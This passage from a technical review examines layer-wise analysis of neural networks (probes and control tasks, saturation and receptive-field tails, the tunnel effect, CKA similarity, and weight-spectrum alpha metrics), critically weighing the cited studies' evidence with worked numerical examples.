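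When Belrose and colleagues gave three models prompts with incorrect worked examples, the answers were most accurate at an intermediate layer and fell to chance level at the last. A plausible explanation is that the later layers followed the pattern in the prompt, which training had rewarded because it usually helps a language model predict the next word.

### Why middle layers can be better than the last

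Many applications use a language model's activations at one layer instead of its prediction. These activations serve as a summary of a text, called an embedding, for sorting, searching or comparing texts. Engineers usually take the embedding from the last layer. In *Layer by Layer*, Skean, Arefin and colleagues (2025) tested every layer on 32 such tasks, including classifying customer questions and grouping scientific papers by subject. They used transformers such as Pythia, Llama 3 and BERT, as well as Mamba, which has a different architecture.

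In nearly every task, some intermediate layer did better than the last layer. The average gain was between 2% and 16% in absolute terms, and the best layer was often near the middle. Choosing the best of a few dozen layers guarantees some advantage over any particular one, so a gain of 2% isn't very striking. It is much harder for selection to explain a gain of 16%, or why the best layers cluster around the same depth.

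Late layers can improve next-token prediction while making text embeddings worse, because training rewards only the prediction. In the Pythia family, the tuned lens shows next-token predictions generally improving from each layer to the next, while Skean and colleagues found the best text embeddings around the middle. Worse embeddings in the last layers therefore don't mean that those layers are badly trained, and anyone who ranks layers by probe accuracy has to say what the probe predicts.

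Skean and colleagues attribute the peak mainly to autoregressive training, in which a model predicts each token from the ones before it. They argue that this leads the middle layers to compress the input, keeping what matters and discarding noise. Their tests of five image transformers give this some support. Four became steadily more accurate towards the last layer, while AIM, which is autoregressive and predicts an image patch by patch, was most accurate in the middle.

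But BERT isn't autoregressive, and its best embeddings also came before the last layer. It fills in missing words using the text on both sides, and its middle layers show little compression. Skean and colleagues also mention a simpler explanation, that the last layers specialise in the training task. That fits BERT, but not MAE, an image transformer that learns by filling in missing patches and still improves up to its last layer. Neither explanation fits all the models, and separating them would require training the same architecture on the same data with different objectives.

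### When the probe learns the task itself

A probe has its own weights, so it may succeed because of what it has learned rather than what the layer represents. *Designing and Contextualising Probes for African Languages* (2025) gives the example of a probe that learns to label the word "walk" as a verb. The probe can do this just by recognising the word, even if the layer doesn't represent the word's role in the sentence.

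Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed a way to measure this. They gave each word in the vocabulary a random part of speech, the same one wherever the word appears. A probe can learn these labels only by identifying words and memorising their tags. The difference between its accuracy on the real task and on this control task is its selectivity. They tested probes on the first layer of ELMo, a language model from 2018:

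| Probe | Real parts of speech | Random parts of speech | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| One hidden layer of 1,000 units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| One hidden layer of 10 units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The three probes perform almost equally well on the real task, but the large nonlinear one can memorise nearly everything, so its success is weak evidence about what ELMo encodes. Dropout, the usual way to limit memorisation in such probes, did not reliably help.

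Control tasks can also change which layer looks best. ELMo's first layer gave slightly higher accuracy than its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but the second had higher selectivity (31.4 against 26.0). Selectivity was higher only because accuracy on the control task fell from 71.2% to 65.2%. Word identity seems to be easier to read from the first layer, which helps a probe memorise. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey, treats high selectivity as a sign that the representation genuinely encodes the property. The ELMo result suggests more caution, since selectivity also rises when a layer merely makes the words harder to identify.

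*Probing via Prompting* (2022) uses prompts in place of a separate classifier. This method reached 74.48% accuracy on random part-of-speech labels. Hewitt and Liang's measure therefore ranked it as the least selective probe in the comparison, but the paper's other tests suggested the opposite. The measure assumes that only the probe can be responsible for success on random labels, but the representation may also make those labels easier to learn.

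The best control depends on what else could explain the probe's success. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) uses probes to predict whether copying an activation from a model's step-by-step reasoning into another run will succeed. Copies from early in the reasoning succeed more often, so a probe could score well by detecting only the position. One control therefore shuffles the labels among activations from the same position. All 50 probes scored higher on the real labels than on the shuffled ones, by an average of 0.284 for one model and 0.263 for another, on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect separation.

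The tuned lens avoids much of the problem because it is trained to match the model's own predictions, and learning facts that the model lacks would not help it do so. GRAPHIC's probes are also trained this way when $\lambda = 0$. This works only for the network's own task, so an experimenter still needs outside labels and a control to find out whether a layer represents something else, such as parts of speech or a hospital's stamp.

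### Readable, used and well trained

Even a perfectly selective probe shows only that information can be read from a layer, not that the model uses it. Belrose and colleagues tested whether the model used the information their lens read. They searched for the directions in the residual stream whose removal most changed the lens's prediction, then removed the same directions from the running model. At layer 18 of Pythia 410M, the effects on the lens and on the model had a rank correlation of 0.89, and no direction had a large effect on the lens but little effect on the model. This is good evidence that the model uses what the lens reads at that layer. The result doesn't carry over to an ordinary probe, which is trained on outside labels and may rely on a direction that the later layers don't use.

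Low accuracy can also mislead. In the chip example, a linear probe on the layer that outputs $a$ and $b$ scores at most 75%, yet the layer contains everything needed to compute the secret. A nonlinear probe would recover the secret, but it might do so by performing a computation that the network hasn't done. Hewitt and Liang had the same problem when they predicted which word each word in a sentence depends on. A nonlinear probe raised accuracy from 89.0% to 92.3%, but control accuracy rose much more, from 82.4% to 93.0%. The extra 3.3 points may come from information stored nonlinearly or from the probe being more powerful. In the chip example, probing for $a$ and $b$ separately would settle the matter, but only because the experimenter knows that the secret is computed from them.

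A probe also doesn't measure how well training has optimised a layer. In the three-weight network, a linear probe that predicts the severity score multiplies the activation by a weight of its own, so it can correct any scaling error. It predicts the score perfectly from $h_1$, $h_2$ or $y$, whether the network has its starting weights (1, 1, 1) or its finished weights (2, 1, 1). Correcting the under-optimised middle layer of (2, 0.5, 1) doesn't change the probe's accuracy either.

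## The geometry of each layer's activations

Measuring the shape of a layer's activations requires no labels, unlike training a probe. If a layer has 512 units, each image produces 512 numbers, which are the coordinates of a point in 512-dimensional space. A thousand images produce a cloud of a thousand points. The cloud may spread out in hundreds of directions or vary mostly along a few. Two layers may arrange the same images in nearly the same way or quite differently.

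### Saturation

The covariance matrix of a layer's activations records how much each pair of units varies together. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions through the cloud, and each eigenvalue $\lambda_i$ is the variance along one of them. Richter, Shenk and colleagues (2021), in *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, sort the eigenvalues from largest to smallest, count how many it takes to explain a chosen share of the variance, usually 99%, and divide by the number of dimensions $d_l$. The result is the layer's saturation:

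$$s_l = \frac{1}{d_l}\,\min\Big\{k : \sum_{i=1}^{k}\lambda_i \ge 0.99\sum_{i=1}^{d_l}\lambda_i\Big\}$$

Suppose a layer has four units and the eigenvalues are 6, 3, 0.95 and 0.05, which add up to 10. The two largest explain 90% of the variance and the three largest explain 99.5%. The layer needs three of its four directions, so its saturation is 75%.

The training program can keep running totals for the covariance matrix during ordinary forward passes. This takes about as much computation as running the layer a second time, and much less than fitting a probe. In a convolutional layer, each position in the image counts as a separate observation and each channel as a dimension.

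Some of the remaining directions also affect accuracy. Richter and colleagues projected the output of every layer onto its highest-variance directions and measured accuracy again. When they kept 99.95% of the variance in each layer of VGG-19, accuracy did not change, even though only about 1,841 of the network's 5,860 directions remained. In VGG-13, keeping 99.9% raised accuracy by 0.17 percentage points, which suggests that some of the discarded directions held noise. But at the 99% threshold, VGG-19 lost 36 points and VGG-13 lost about 2. The average saturation of VGG-19 at that threshold was 22%, so at least some of the other 78% of directions were necessary for its accuracy.

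A single direction with very large variance can also distort saturation. If the eigenvalue of 6 in the example grew to 600, that direction alone would explain 99.3% of the variance and saturation would fall to 25%, even though the other three directions hadn't changed. The massive activations in some transformers could have this effect. Saturation also doesn't show whether a layer's weights are good. Each layer of the three-weight network has only one activation, so its saturation is 100% whether its weights are good or bad.

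### Tails and the size of the image

Comparing saturation across a network's layers is more informative than looking at a single value. The pattern across layers is reproducible. Over 100 training runs each of VGG-16 and ResNet-18, saturation varied less than accuracy did. In *Size Matters*, Richter, Byttner and colleagues (2021) trained VGG-16 on CIFAR-10, the ten-class counterpart of CIFAR-100. Saturation showed a tail pattern, dropping at the eighth convolutional layer and staying low until the output. Probes on these later layers were about as accurate as the whole network, so the layers were not making the classes any easier to separate.

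They then trained ResNet-18 on the same photographs at three sizes. Enlarging a 32-pixel photograph adds no detail, but it changed both the accuracy and the layers that did the work:

| Image width | Accuracy | Layers where probe accuracy improved most |
|---|---|---|
| 32 pixels | 84.64% | First two thirds |
| 224 pixels | 92.79% | Spread across the network |
| 1,024 pixels | 86.77% | Second half |

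In another experiment, VGG-16 trained on ImageNet photographs shrunk to 32 pixels reached 15% of the accuracy it had at 224 pixels. When Richter and colleagues enlarged the shrunken photographs back to 224 pixels, the figure rose to 66%, even though enlarging them did not restore the lost detail.

They explain tails by the receptive field, the square of the input image that can affect a unit. It starts at one pixel and grows with each convolutional or pooling layer:

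$$r_l = r_{l-1} + (k_l - 1)\prod_{i=1}^{l-1}s_i$$

Here $k_l$ is the width of the filter or pooling window and $s_i$ is the stride of an earlier layer. (*Size Matters* prints $k_l - 2$, which must be a slip, since a filter three pixels wide would then cover only two.) The first seven convolutional layers of VGG-16 have receptive fields of 3, 5, 10, 14, 24, 32 and 40 pixels. The seventh is the first whose receptive field is larger than a 32-pixel image. Units near the centre of its output already receive input from the whole image, so the eighth layer, where the tail begins, has little new information to combine.

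The same calculation predicted where the tail starts in VGG-11, VGG-13 and VGG-19, and in a version of ResNet-18 without residual connections. A further experiment shows that the tail depends on the size of the object rather than the size of the whole image. When Richter and colleagues pasted the 32-pixel photographs onto a black canvas 160 pixels wide, the tail remained. When they enlarged the photographs to 160 pixels, the work was spread quite differently across the layers.

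A plausible explanation for the low saturation in a tail is that its positions encode nearly the same thing, so their activations vary in fewer directions. Richter and colleagues fitted a separate probe at every position of VGG-16's layers. In early layers, the central positions gave the best predictions and the corners the worst. In the tail, more and more positions had information about the entire image, until all of them predicted equally well.

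Residual connections weaken the rule. They carry features with small receptive fields past layers that would otherwise have absorbed them, so later layers can still combine them. Probe accuracy in ResNet-18 and ResNet-34 kept rising well past the calculated start of the tail. In the tail of ResNet-34 it zigzagged, apparently because the network bypassed some blocks, much as Alain and Bengio's 128-layer network bypassed half of its layers.

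Papers define a tail differently, so their results on tails may not be directly comparable. In *Feature Space Saturation during Training*, a tail is at least three consecutive layers whose average saturation is at least 50% below the average of the rest. *Size Matters* describes it as a run of layers with "significantly less saturation" and gives no threshold. *Exploring the Properties and Evolution of Neural Network Eigenspaces during Training* (Richter, Malihi and colleagues, 2021) uses a threshold of half the average of all other layers, with no minimum length. Two layers at 15% in a network whose other layers are at 40% would be a tail in *Exploring the Properties* but not in *Feature Space Saturation*. A run of layers at 25% in the same network could be a tail only in *Size Matters*.

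The tail does not seem to depend on how much spare capacity a network has. When Richter and colleagues cut the number of filters in every VGG layer to an eighth, saturation rose and accuracy fell, but processing did not shift into the idle layers. Average saturation also rose with the difficulty of the task, from handwritten digits to the thousand classes of ImageNet. Average saturation therefore roughly indicates load, while the pattern across layers indicates a mismatch between the network and the image size, which redesigning the network can remove.

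During training, saturation started low, rose from epoch to epoch, and levelled off at about the same pace as the loss. Tails were visible early, so an engineer could find one without finishing the run. But saturation did not help detect overfitting. When small fully connected networks trained for too long, their validation loss rose while their saturation barely changed.

### The tunnel effect

Masarczyk, Ostaszewski and colleagues (2023), in *The Tunnel Effect*, describe a similar split and argue that the later layers do harm. The early layers, which they call the extractor, make the classes linearly separable. The remaining layers, the tunnel, compress the result and add little to accuracy. They put the end of the extractor at the layer where a linear probe reaches 95% of the network's final accuracy:

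| Network | Total layers | Layers in the extractor, CIFAR-10 | Layers in the extractor, CIFAR-100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected | 13 | 4 | not reported |
| VGG-19 | 19 | 7 | 8 |
| ResNet-34 | 34 | 20 | 29 |

They measured compression by numerical rank, the number of singular values of the covariance matrix larger than a thousandth of the largest. A covariance matrix's singular values are the same as its eigenvalues. This threshold is much less strict than the one for saturation. The layer with eigenvalues 6, 3, 0.95 and 0.05 has numerical rank 4, because all four exceed 0.006. Even so, the rank in the tunnels of the fully connected network and VGG-19 fell to about 10, the number of classes.

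Compressing this way suits classification, which only requires mapping all the images of a class to the same place and keeping the ten places apart. In the extreme case, called neural collapse, the cloud shrinks to ten points, which vary in at most nine directions. A layer with 512 channels would then have a saturation below 2%. In VGG-19, images of the same class moved closer together through the tunnel, and the centres of the classes moved apart.

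The compression also discards differences that another task may need. When Masarczyk and colleagues trained networks on CIFAR-10 and fitted probes for ten classes from CIFAR-100, the best layer was usually the last one before the tunnel. Beyond that layer, accuracy on the new classes fell along with the rank. After they trained VGG-19 on five classes and then on five others, a new classifier for the original five reached 74.4% accuracy using the extractor's output but only 56.1% using the output at the end of a tunnel. The best text embeddings in Skean and colleagues' language models also came from before the last layer, though next-token prediction is a very different task from sorting images into ten classes.

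The tunnel in VGG-19 begins at the eighth layer, which is also where the tail begins according to the receptive-field calculation. But the receptive field can't explain the tunnel in a fully connected network, where even the first-layer units receive the whole image. Nor can it explain why ResNet-34 used nine more layers for CIFAR-100 than for CIFAR-10, since the images in both datasets are the same size. The number of classes evidently also matters. Enlarging VGG-19's training set without adding classes didn't change the tunnel's length.

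### When tunnels appear

Masarczyk and colleagues used only small images and expected tunnels in most modern networks. In *What Variables Affect Out-of-Distribution Generalization in Pretrained Models?* (2024), Harun, Lee and colleagues tested this expectation with 64 networks, most of them trained on 100 classes from ImageNet. For each network, they fitted probes to every layer on eight other datasets and compared the second-to-last layer with the best one. For example, if the best layer scores 50% and the second-to-last scores 35%, the network retains 70% of its performance. They call the tunnel strong if the network retains less than 80%, averaged over the eight datasets.

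By this standard, 39 of the 64 networks had strong tunnels, 13 had medium ones, 8 had weak ones and 4 had practically none. These proportions depend on which networks Harun and colleagues chose to train, so the differences between training conditions are more informative. In pairs of otherwise identical networks, randomly cropping and flipping the training images raised average retention from 64% to 78%. In one 17-layer network, the tunnel ran from layer 9 to layer 16 with images 32 pixels wide, but only from layer 13 to layer 16 with images 224 pixels wide. Among publicly available networks trained on all 1,000 ImageNet classes, only ResNet-50 had a tunnel.

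Harun and colleagues also fitted a statistical model to rank the causes. The number of classes had the largest effect on retention, followed by augmentation. The number of weights per training image, which Masarczyk and colleagues had considered the main cause, had a minor effect. The model explained 62% of the variation in retention, so the ranking is less certain than the paired comparison for augmentation. Together, these results mean that a tunnel found on CIFAR-10 is weak evidence about a network trained on large, varied images.

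They also found that Masarczyk and colleagues' method can place the start of the tunnel too late. The method puts it at the layer where the probe for the training classes reaches 95% of its final accuracy. In the 17-layer network with small images, that was layer 14, but accuracy on other datasets began to fall five layers earlier, at layer 9.

The output step may also contribute to the compression. *Unpacking Softmax* (2025) varied the softmax temperature, a number that divides the logits before the softmax is applied. Smaller logits at the start of training led to more compressed representations and worse performance on unfamiliar data. Compression in the late layers could therefore be partly due to a setting outside them. *Simplifying Neural Networks During Training* (2026), by contrast, treats tunnels as an opportunity to shrink a network while it trains.

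### Comparing one layer with another

Saturation and rank describe one cloud at a time. Two layers can have the same saturation and arrange the images in completely different ways, so researchers also need a way to compare clouds. They can't compare the layers unit by unit, because the numbering of units is arbitrary and the layers may have different widths.

An early answer was singular vector canonical correlation analysis, or SVCCA, which Maithra Raghu and colleagues introduced in 2017. It keeps the directions that explain 99% of the variance in each layer, then looks for combinations of units in one layer that correlate with combinations in the other. Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, is now more common. Let $X$ and $Y$ hold the activations of two layers, with one row per example, one column per unit, and the mean of every column set to zero. The linear version is

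$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y) = \frac{\|X^\top Y\|_F^2}{\|X^\top X\|_F\,\|Y^\top Y\|_F}$$

where $\|\cdot\|_F$ is the square root of the sum of squared entries. An equivalent calculation makes a table for each layer of how similar every pair of examples is, and then compares the two tables. *Representation Potentials of Foundation Models for Multimodal Alignment* (2025) describes the score as the cosine of the angle between the tables. It is 1 when they match up to an overall scale, and rotating or uniformly rescaling either cloud doesn't change it.

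*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks* (2019) notes that the main difference between CKA and SVCCA is that stretching a cloud of activations in one direction changes CKA. Suppose two layers both encode a shadow's size and position, and the two features are uncorrelated. One layer gives them equal strength, and the other makes position three times as strong as size. SVCCA scores this pair 1, because a linear transformation turns one layer into the other. CKA scores it 0.78, although a linear probe could read both features from either layer.

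This sensitivity has advantages. According to *Correcting Biased Centered Kernel Alignment Measures in Biological and Artificial Neural Networks* (2024), the 2019 paper that introduced CKA to deep learning found that CKA could detect the similarity between corresponding layers of networks trained from different random starts, while several earlier measures could not.

### Blocks of similar layers, and the order in which layers settle

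An experimenter can compute CKA for every pair of layers in a network and display the scores as a grid. In a fully connected network with 12 hidden layers, Masarczyk and colleagues found that the representations changed a lot in the early layers and then stayed similar throughout the tunnel. The tunnel appears in the grid as a bright block. Earlier researchers had found such blocks in large ResNets.

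The layers in a block are not necessarily redundant. When Masarczyk and colleagues reset the tunnel weights of a VGG-19 to their values before training, accuracy fell substantially, even though these weights had changed much less than those of the extractor. A layer that rotates the cloud has a CKA of exactly 1 with its input, and the layers above it may depend on that rotation.

Raghu and colleagues compared each layer during training with its own final state and found that layers settled in order from input to output. Zeiler and Fergus's pictures had suggested the same order.

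Masarczyk and colleagues found that the weights of the late layers in their VGG-19 changed least and settled early. This looks like the reverse of the previous finding, but the two are compatible because a layer's activations depend on every layer before it. In the three-weight network with $w_2$ frozen at 0.5, the activation $h_2$ still doubles if $w_1$ doubles. Any measure based on activations will show a late layer changing for as long as the early ones do, even if the late layer's own weights have stopped changing. An engineer deciding when to freeze a layer should therefore look at its weights as well.

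The rank of the deeper layers in that VGG-19 collapsed within the first 75 training steps. Richter and colleagues instead saw saturation start low and rise, but they measured it once per epoch. An epoch of CIFAR-10 takes about 390 steps at their batch size of 128, so any such collapse would have ended before their first measurement.

### How CKA can mislead

CKA gives the most weight to the features that vary most. Suppose two layers share one feature with a strength of 10, and each also has a feature with a strength of 1 that the other lacks. If all three features are uncorrelated, CKA is 0.9999. A bright block in a grid may therefore mean only that the layers share one dominant direction, and a small feature that detects a hospital's stamp could appear or disappear within the block without visibly changing it.

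Too few examples can also inflate the score. For two layers of $p$ independent random units and $n$ examples, CKA is about $p/(p+n)$. Two unrelated layers of 1,000 units thus score about 0.91 on 100 images, but only 0.09 on 10,000. With so many units, every image is about equally far from every other, so the two tables look the same.

Scores can also be too low. *Discovering alternative solutions beyond the simplicity bias in recurrent neural networks* (2025) considers two copies of the same representation and adds strong, task-irrelevant noise to one of them. If the representation uses $k$ directions and there are $P$ examples, CKA falls to at most about $\sqrt{k/P}$. With 4 directions and 400 examples, this limit is about 0.1, even though the original information is still there. *Contravariance Theory* (2026) constructs pairs of representations that compute the same function while their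 linear CKA approaches zero. Strengthening or duplicating some features is enough to change the score.

Defenders of CKA can point to an unbiased version that corrects for small samples. A variant in *RL's Razor* (2025) counts only pairs of examples that are close neighbours in both layers, so a few distant points can't dominate the score. *Contravariance Theory* itself shows that the score becomes reliable once both representations are in a standard form, without arbitrary strengths and duplicates. It also proves that high linear CKA guarantees high similarity by two other measures, which test how well one cloud can be rotated and rescaled to fit the other and how well regression can predict one from the other.

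I find the last reply only partly reassuring, because those measures also give most weight to the directions with the most variance. Still, it makes a high score on a large sample better evidence than a low one. Agreement between measures also strengthens the evidence. In the 2019 study of recurrent networks, SVCCA and CKA both grouped networks by architecture, so a quirk of either measure is unlikely to be responsible.

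### Telling memorisation from learning

A large network can memorise its training images even when their labels are shuffled, but what it learns then doesn't apply to new images. Khaitan and Banerjee (2026), in *A New Framework to Analyse the Distributional Robustness of Deep Neural Networks*, tested whether this memorisation can be detected from the network's activations. They trained the image network InceptionV3 on ImageNet with shuffled labels and compared it with an untrained copy and one trained normally.

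One measure was based on the distance between the activations of different classes. It was 13.6 in the untrained network, 15.7 in the ordinarily trained one and 29.6 in the one that had memorised meaningless labels, so the last appeared to separate the classes best.

Khaitan and Banerjee's own method examines paths, meaning connections between two units. A path contributes its weight times the incoming activation, $N_{ij} = w_{ij}a_j$. They count it as significant if

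$$|N_{ij}| > n\sum_k N_{ik}$$

where $n$ is the number of inputs to the layer. For every class they record how often each path is significant, and then measure how much these frequencies differ between classes. The average difference was 0.008 in the untrained network, 0.012 after training on shuffled labels and 0.365 after ordinary training. A small network trained on CIFAR-10 gave a similar result, with 0.012, 0.012 and 0.282.

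The separation is large, but it may have less to do with paths than the name implies. If the contributions to a unit sum to less than zero, the threshold is negative and every path into that unit is significant. Contributions of 1, −1 and −1 give a threshold of −3, so all three paths count, while contributions of 3, −1 and −1 give a threshold of 3, so none do. As printed, the rule largely records whether each unit's total input is positive or negative, and a much simpler measurement might work as well.

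Other parts of the evidence are weaker. Khaitan and Banerjee write that ordinary training reduces the variability of paths within a class, but in their figures for InceptionV3 it rises from 0.043 to 0.299. They tested only fully connected layers, which in most of these networks means the last one. Their method also needs correctly labelled images, and anyone who has those can detect a network that memorised shuffled labels by measuring its accuracy on them. The method would be more useful if it could detect partial memorisation in a network with good accuracy, but they did not test this.

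### Detecting mistakes from activations across depth

In *Detecting Neural Network Failures Through Spectral Analysis of Internal Activations*, Arunan (2026) instead tried to predict individual mistakes. The method records activations at five depths of a ResNet-50 that classifies CIFAR-10 with 94% accuracy. It summarises each set of activations with tools from signal processing and passes the summaries to a small second network, which estimates whether the classification is wrong.

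Arunan measured success by AUROC, the chance that the detector gives a randomly chosen mistake a higher score than a randomly chosen correct answer. Three runs that differed only in their random seed scored 90.9%, 50.0% (no better than guessing) and 96.2%, which Arunan reports as 79.0% plus or minus 25.3. With three runs this far apart, a 95% confidence interval for the average extends from about 16% to beyond 100%, so the experiment doesn't establish that the method beats guessing on average.

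The comparison methods also did suspiciously badly. The classifier's own confidence scored 50.5%, which suggests it was about as confident in its mistakes as in its correct answers. That would be unusual for a classifier this accurate. Another standard method scored 32.7%. Reversing its answers would have given 67.3%, better than any other comparison method, so Arunan may have made an error in running or scoring the comparison methods.

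Arunan's explanation is that the frequency content of the activations changes more between layers when the network is about to make a mistake. The measured change was 6.99 for mistakes and 6.86 for correct answers, a real but tiny difference. If both sets of values follow a bell curve, that difference alone would give an AUROC of about 54%. Removing the frequency measurements from the detector raised its score from 90.9% to 95.8%, but Arunan ran that comparison with only one seed, and a five-point change means little when changing the seed can move the score by 46 points. In preliminary experiments with the shallower ResNet-18, the detector scored 51.9%, and Arunan suggests that the method needs a deeper network. An unlucky seed would explain the low score equally well, since one run in three had already failed on ResNet-50.

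## The spectrum of each layer's weights

Probes and saturation both require running examples through the network, but Charles Martin and Michael Mahoney proposed a method that needs no data. They claim that training leaves a recognisable pattern in each layer's weights, and that this pattern shows how well the layer is trained. If they are right, engineers could check a published model layer by layer even when its developers have not released the training data.

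### From a weight matrix to alpha

Martin and Hinrichs (2025), in *SETOL*, describe the calculation, which an open-source program called WeightWatcher automates. It takes a layer's weight matrix $W$, with $N$ rows and $M$ columns ($N \ge M$), and forms the correlation matrix

$$X = \frac{1}{N} W^\top W$$

Each eigenvalue of $X$ measures how strongly the weights stretch one direction, and the full set of eigenvalues is the layer's spectrum.

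The next step compares the spectrum with that of a random matrix. If the weights are independent random numbers with mean zero and variance $\sigma^2$, nearly all the eigenvalues of a large matrix fall between two edges given by the Marchenko–Pastur law:

$$\lambda^{\pm} = \sigma^2\left(1 \pm \sqrt{M/N}\right)^2$$

With $\sigma^2 = 1$, the range is 0 to 4 for a square matrix and 0.25 to 2.25 for one with four times as many rows as columns. Eigenvalues well above the upper edge suggest that the weights are no longer independent.

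In trained layers, the large eigenvalues often form a long tail. The program fits a power law to it, $\rho(\lambda) \propto \lambda^{-\alpha}$, starting at some value $\lambda_0$. A smaller exponent $\alpha$, or alpha, means a heavier tail. With an alpha of 2, a tenth of the eigenvalues in the tail are more than ten times $\lambda_0$. With an alpha of 4, only one in a thousand are. If $n$ eigenvalues lie above $\lambda_0$, the standard estimate is

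$$\alpha = 1 + \frac{n}{\sum_{i} \ln(\lambda_i/\lambda_0)}$$

The program tries many values of $\lambda_0$ and keeps the one for which the fitted curve lies closest to the measured eigenvalues.

Martin and Hinrichs call a layer well trained if alpha is between 2 and 6, with 2 as the ideal. They call it under-trained above 6 and overfitted below 2. They set the upper limit because training builds up correlations among initially random weights, which makes the tail heavier. Above 6 the tail is so short that it gives little information.

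The lower limit has a mathematical basis. A power-law tail with an alpha of 2 or less has no finite average if it continues indefinitely, and the average eigenvalue of $X$ equals the mean squared weight. Martin and Hinrichs argue that such a matrix is atypical and has probably fitted peculiarities of the training data. (They write that the variance of the eigenvalues becomes infinite below 2, but this already happens at 3. It is the mean that diverges at 2.)

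The limits are approximate. Prakash and Martin (2026), in *Late-Stage Generalization Collapse in Grokking*, put the upper limit at 5 to 6, depending on the matrix's shape. *A Spectral Renormalization-Group View of Learning* (2026) calls the warning bands heuristic.

### Predicting the accuracy of published models

*Heavy-Tailed Universality Predicts Trends in Test Accuracies* (2019) covers nearly 10,000 weight matrices from more than 50 architectures. Alpha was between 2 and 4 in 70–80% of them and below 2 in another 10–20%. By the ranges above, the layers with alpha below 2 were overfitted, even though they came from successful models. Martin and Hinrichs, however, report that values below 2 are rare in the best models.

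To compare whole models, Martin and his collaborators average either alpha or AlphaHat over the layers. AlphaHat is alpha multiplied by $\log_{10}\lambda_{\max}$, the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue. According to Martin and Hinrichs, measures based on the shape of the spectrum, "when used appropriately", predicted the quality of hundreds of published models better than any alternative, including some that used data.

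Simpler measures sometimes worked about as well as alpha. *Why Heavy-Tailed Weight Spectra Predict Model Quality* (Wilson, Hodgkinson and colleagues, 2026) lists the sum of squared weights and the largest eigenvalue, along with the alpha-based measures, as strong predictors for vision models when comparisons stay within a group. Martin and Hinrichs found the largest eigenvalue less reliable than alpha, but useful for matrices too narrow for a good fit. They also report that for transformers, the distance between the fitted power law and the data often predicts quality better than alpha does. This is awkward for the theory, because a layer can fit a power law closely whether its alpha is good or bad.

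AlphaHat also depends on the scale of the weights. If alpha is 3 and the largest eigenvalue is 10, AlphaHat is 3. Dividing every weight by 10 reduces that eigenvalue to 0.1 and AlphaHat to −3, while alpha stays the same. An earlier study found that AlphaHat falls as models improve, the opposite of what SETOL's formulas imply. Martin and Hinrichs suspect that a difference in normalisation explains the discrepancy, but they have not checked this rigorously.

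Mason-Williams, Mason-Williams and Dahlqvist (2026) point out in *Data-Free Metrics Don't Work* that multiplying one layer's weights in a ReLU network by any positive number and dividing the next layer's by the same number leaves the output unchanged. This makes a layer's AlphaHat or largest eigenvalue almost arbitrary. Averaging the logarithm of the largest eigenvalue over layers does help, because the two changes cancel, although they write that averaging doesn't.

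### Two explanations

SETOL, short for "semi-empirical theory of learning", is meant to explain why alpha works. It treats the trained layer as a teacher and defines the layer's quality as the teacher's average agreement with all student matrices that have a similar spectrum. The theory expresses this average in terms of the eigenvalues in the tail. The network's quality is the product of its layers' qualities. This assumes that the layers are independent, which Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge is a mathematical convenience.

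The last step of the argument makes alpha a plausible measure of quality but doesn't derive it. For one model of the tail, the logarithm of the quality grows with $\log\lambda_{\max}$. Martin and Hinrichs then replace $\log\lambda_{\max}$ with $1/\alpha$, "just for illustrative purposes", because the two usually rise and fall together.

SETOL also makes the new prediction that the tail eigenvalues of an ideal layer multiply to 1, as 8, 2, 0.5 and 0.125 do. This condition provides a second way to decide where the tail starts, and in an ideal layer both methods should give the same starting point. The eigenvalues must be normalised in a fixed way, since doubling all four in the example would raise their product to 16.

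Martin and Hinrichs tested the theory on a small network for handwritten digits, using five random starts per setting. As they raised the learning rate to 16 times its default, alpha in the first layer fell towards 2 and the test error also fell. At 32 times the default, alpha dropped below 2 and both training and test error rose sharply. They also used the product rule to find where the tail started in each hidden layer, then discarded everything outside it, and the test error barely changed.

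The theory predicts the turning point near 2, and the second experiment is good evidence that the tail contains most of what the network uses. But the learning rate may have affected alpha and the error separately. An engineer would also have noticed this failure without alpha, because the training error rose too.

Wilson and colleagues offer a statistical explanation that uses only the last layer. They calculate its free energy, a score that is lower when the features reaching the layer explain the training targets better. With $m$ outputs and the best setting of the score's one free parameter, it is

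$$\mathcal{F} = \text{constant} + \frac{1}{2}\log\frac{\frac{1}{m}\mathrm{Tr}(W^\top W)}{\det(W^\top W)^{1/m}}$$

The fraction is the arithmetic mean of the eigenvalues divided by their geometric mean. For eigenvalues of 4 and 1 it is 2.5/2 = 1.25, and for 16 and 1 it is 8.5/4 = 2.125. The score predicted accuracy well across ImageNet classifiers and the Pythia and Qwen3.5 language models.

The fraction is smallest when all the eigenvalues are equal, so a heavier tail isn't always better. Wilson and colleagues derive an optimal heaviness. Their derivation assumes the last layer fits the training targets exactly, although they note that large language models don't reach zero loss. A score for the last layer can help rank models, but it doesn't show which hidden layer is at fault.

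### When a network stops generalising again

In grokking, a network first fits its training data almost perfectly but does badly on new data, and only much later learns to generalise. Prakash and Martin trained such networks for far longer than usual and found a third phase, "anti-grokking", in which test accuracy collapses while training accuracy stays perfect. Someone watching only the training loss would miss this collapse.

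Martin and Hinrichs use correlation traps as their main warning sign. To find one, they shuffle all the entries of a layer's weight matrix, which destroys any learned arrangement, and look for eigenvalues far above the range expected from random weights. A few enormous weights or a shift in the average weight can produce such an eigenvalue. For instance, in a 200×200 matrix whose entries have variance 1, an average of 0.3 produces an eigenvalue of about 20, while the random range ends at 4. Martin and Hinrichs acknowledge that some of these shifts may be harmless.

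*Grokking and Generalization Collapse* (2025) gives trap counts for the same three phases. For a digit classifier trained without weight decay, the two studies report:

| | Before grokking | Best test accuracy | After the collapse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alpha, first layer | 5.0 | 3.6 | 0.9 |
| Alpha, second layer | 2.9 | 2.3 | 1.3 |
| Traps, first layer | 0 | 1 | 7.5 |
| Traps, second layer | 0 | 1 | 1 |

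Both measures changed markedly in the first layer, but the weight norm and three other measures from earlier research on grokking did not reveal the collapse. Weight decay suppressed the traps and reduced the drop in accuracy. This fits the theory but doesn't show that the traps caused the collapse.

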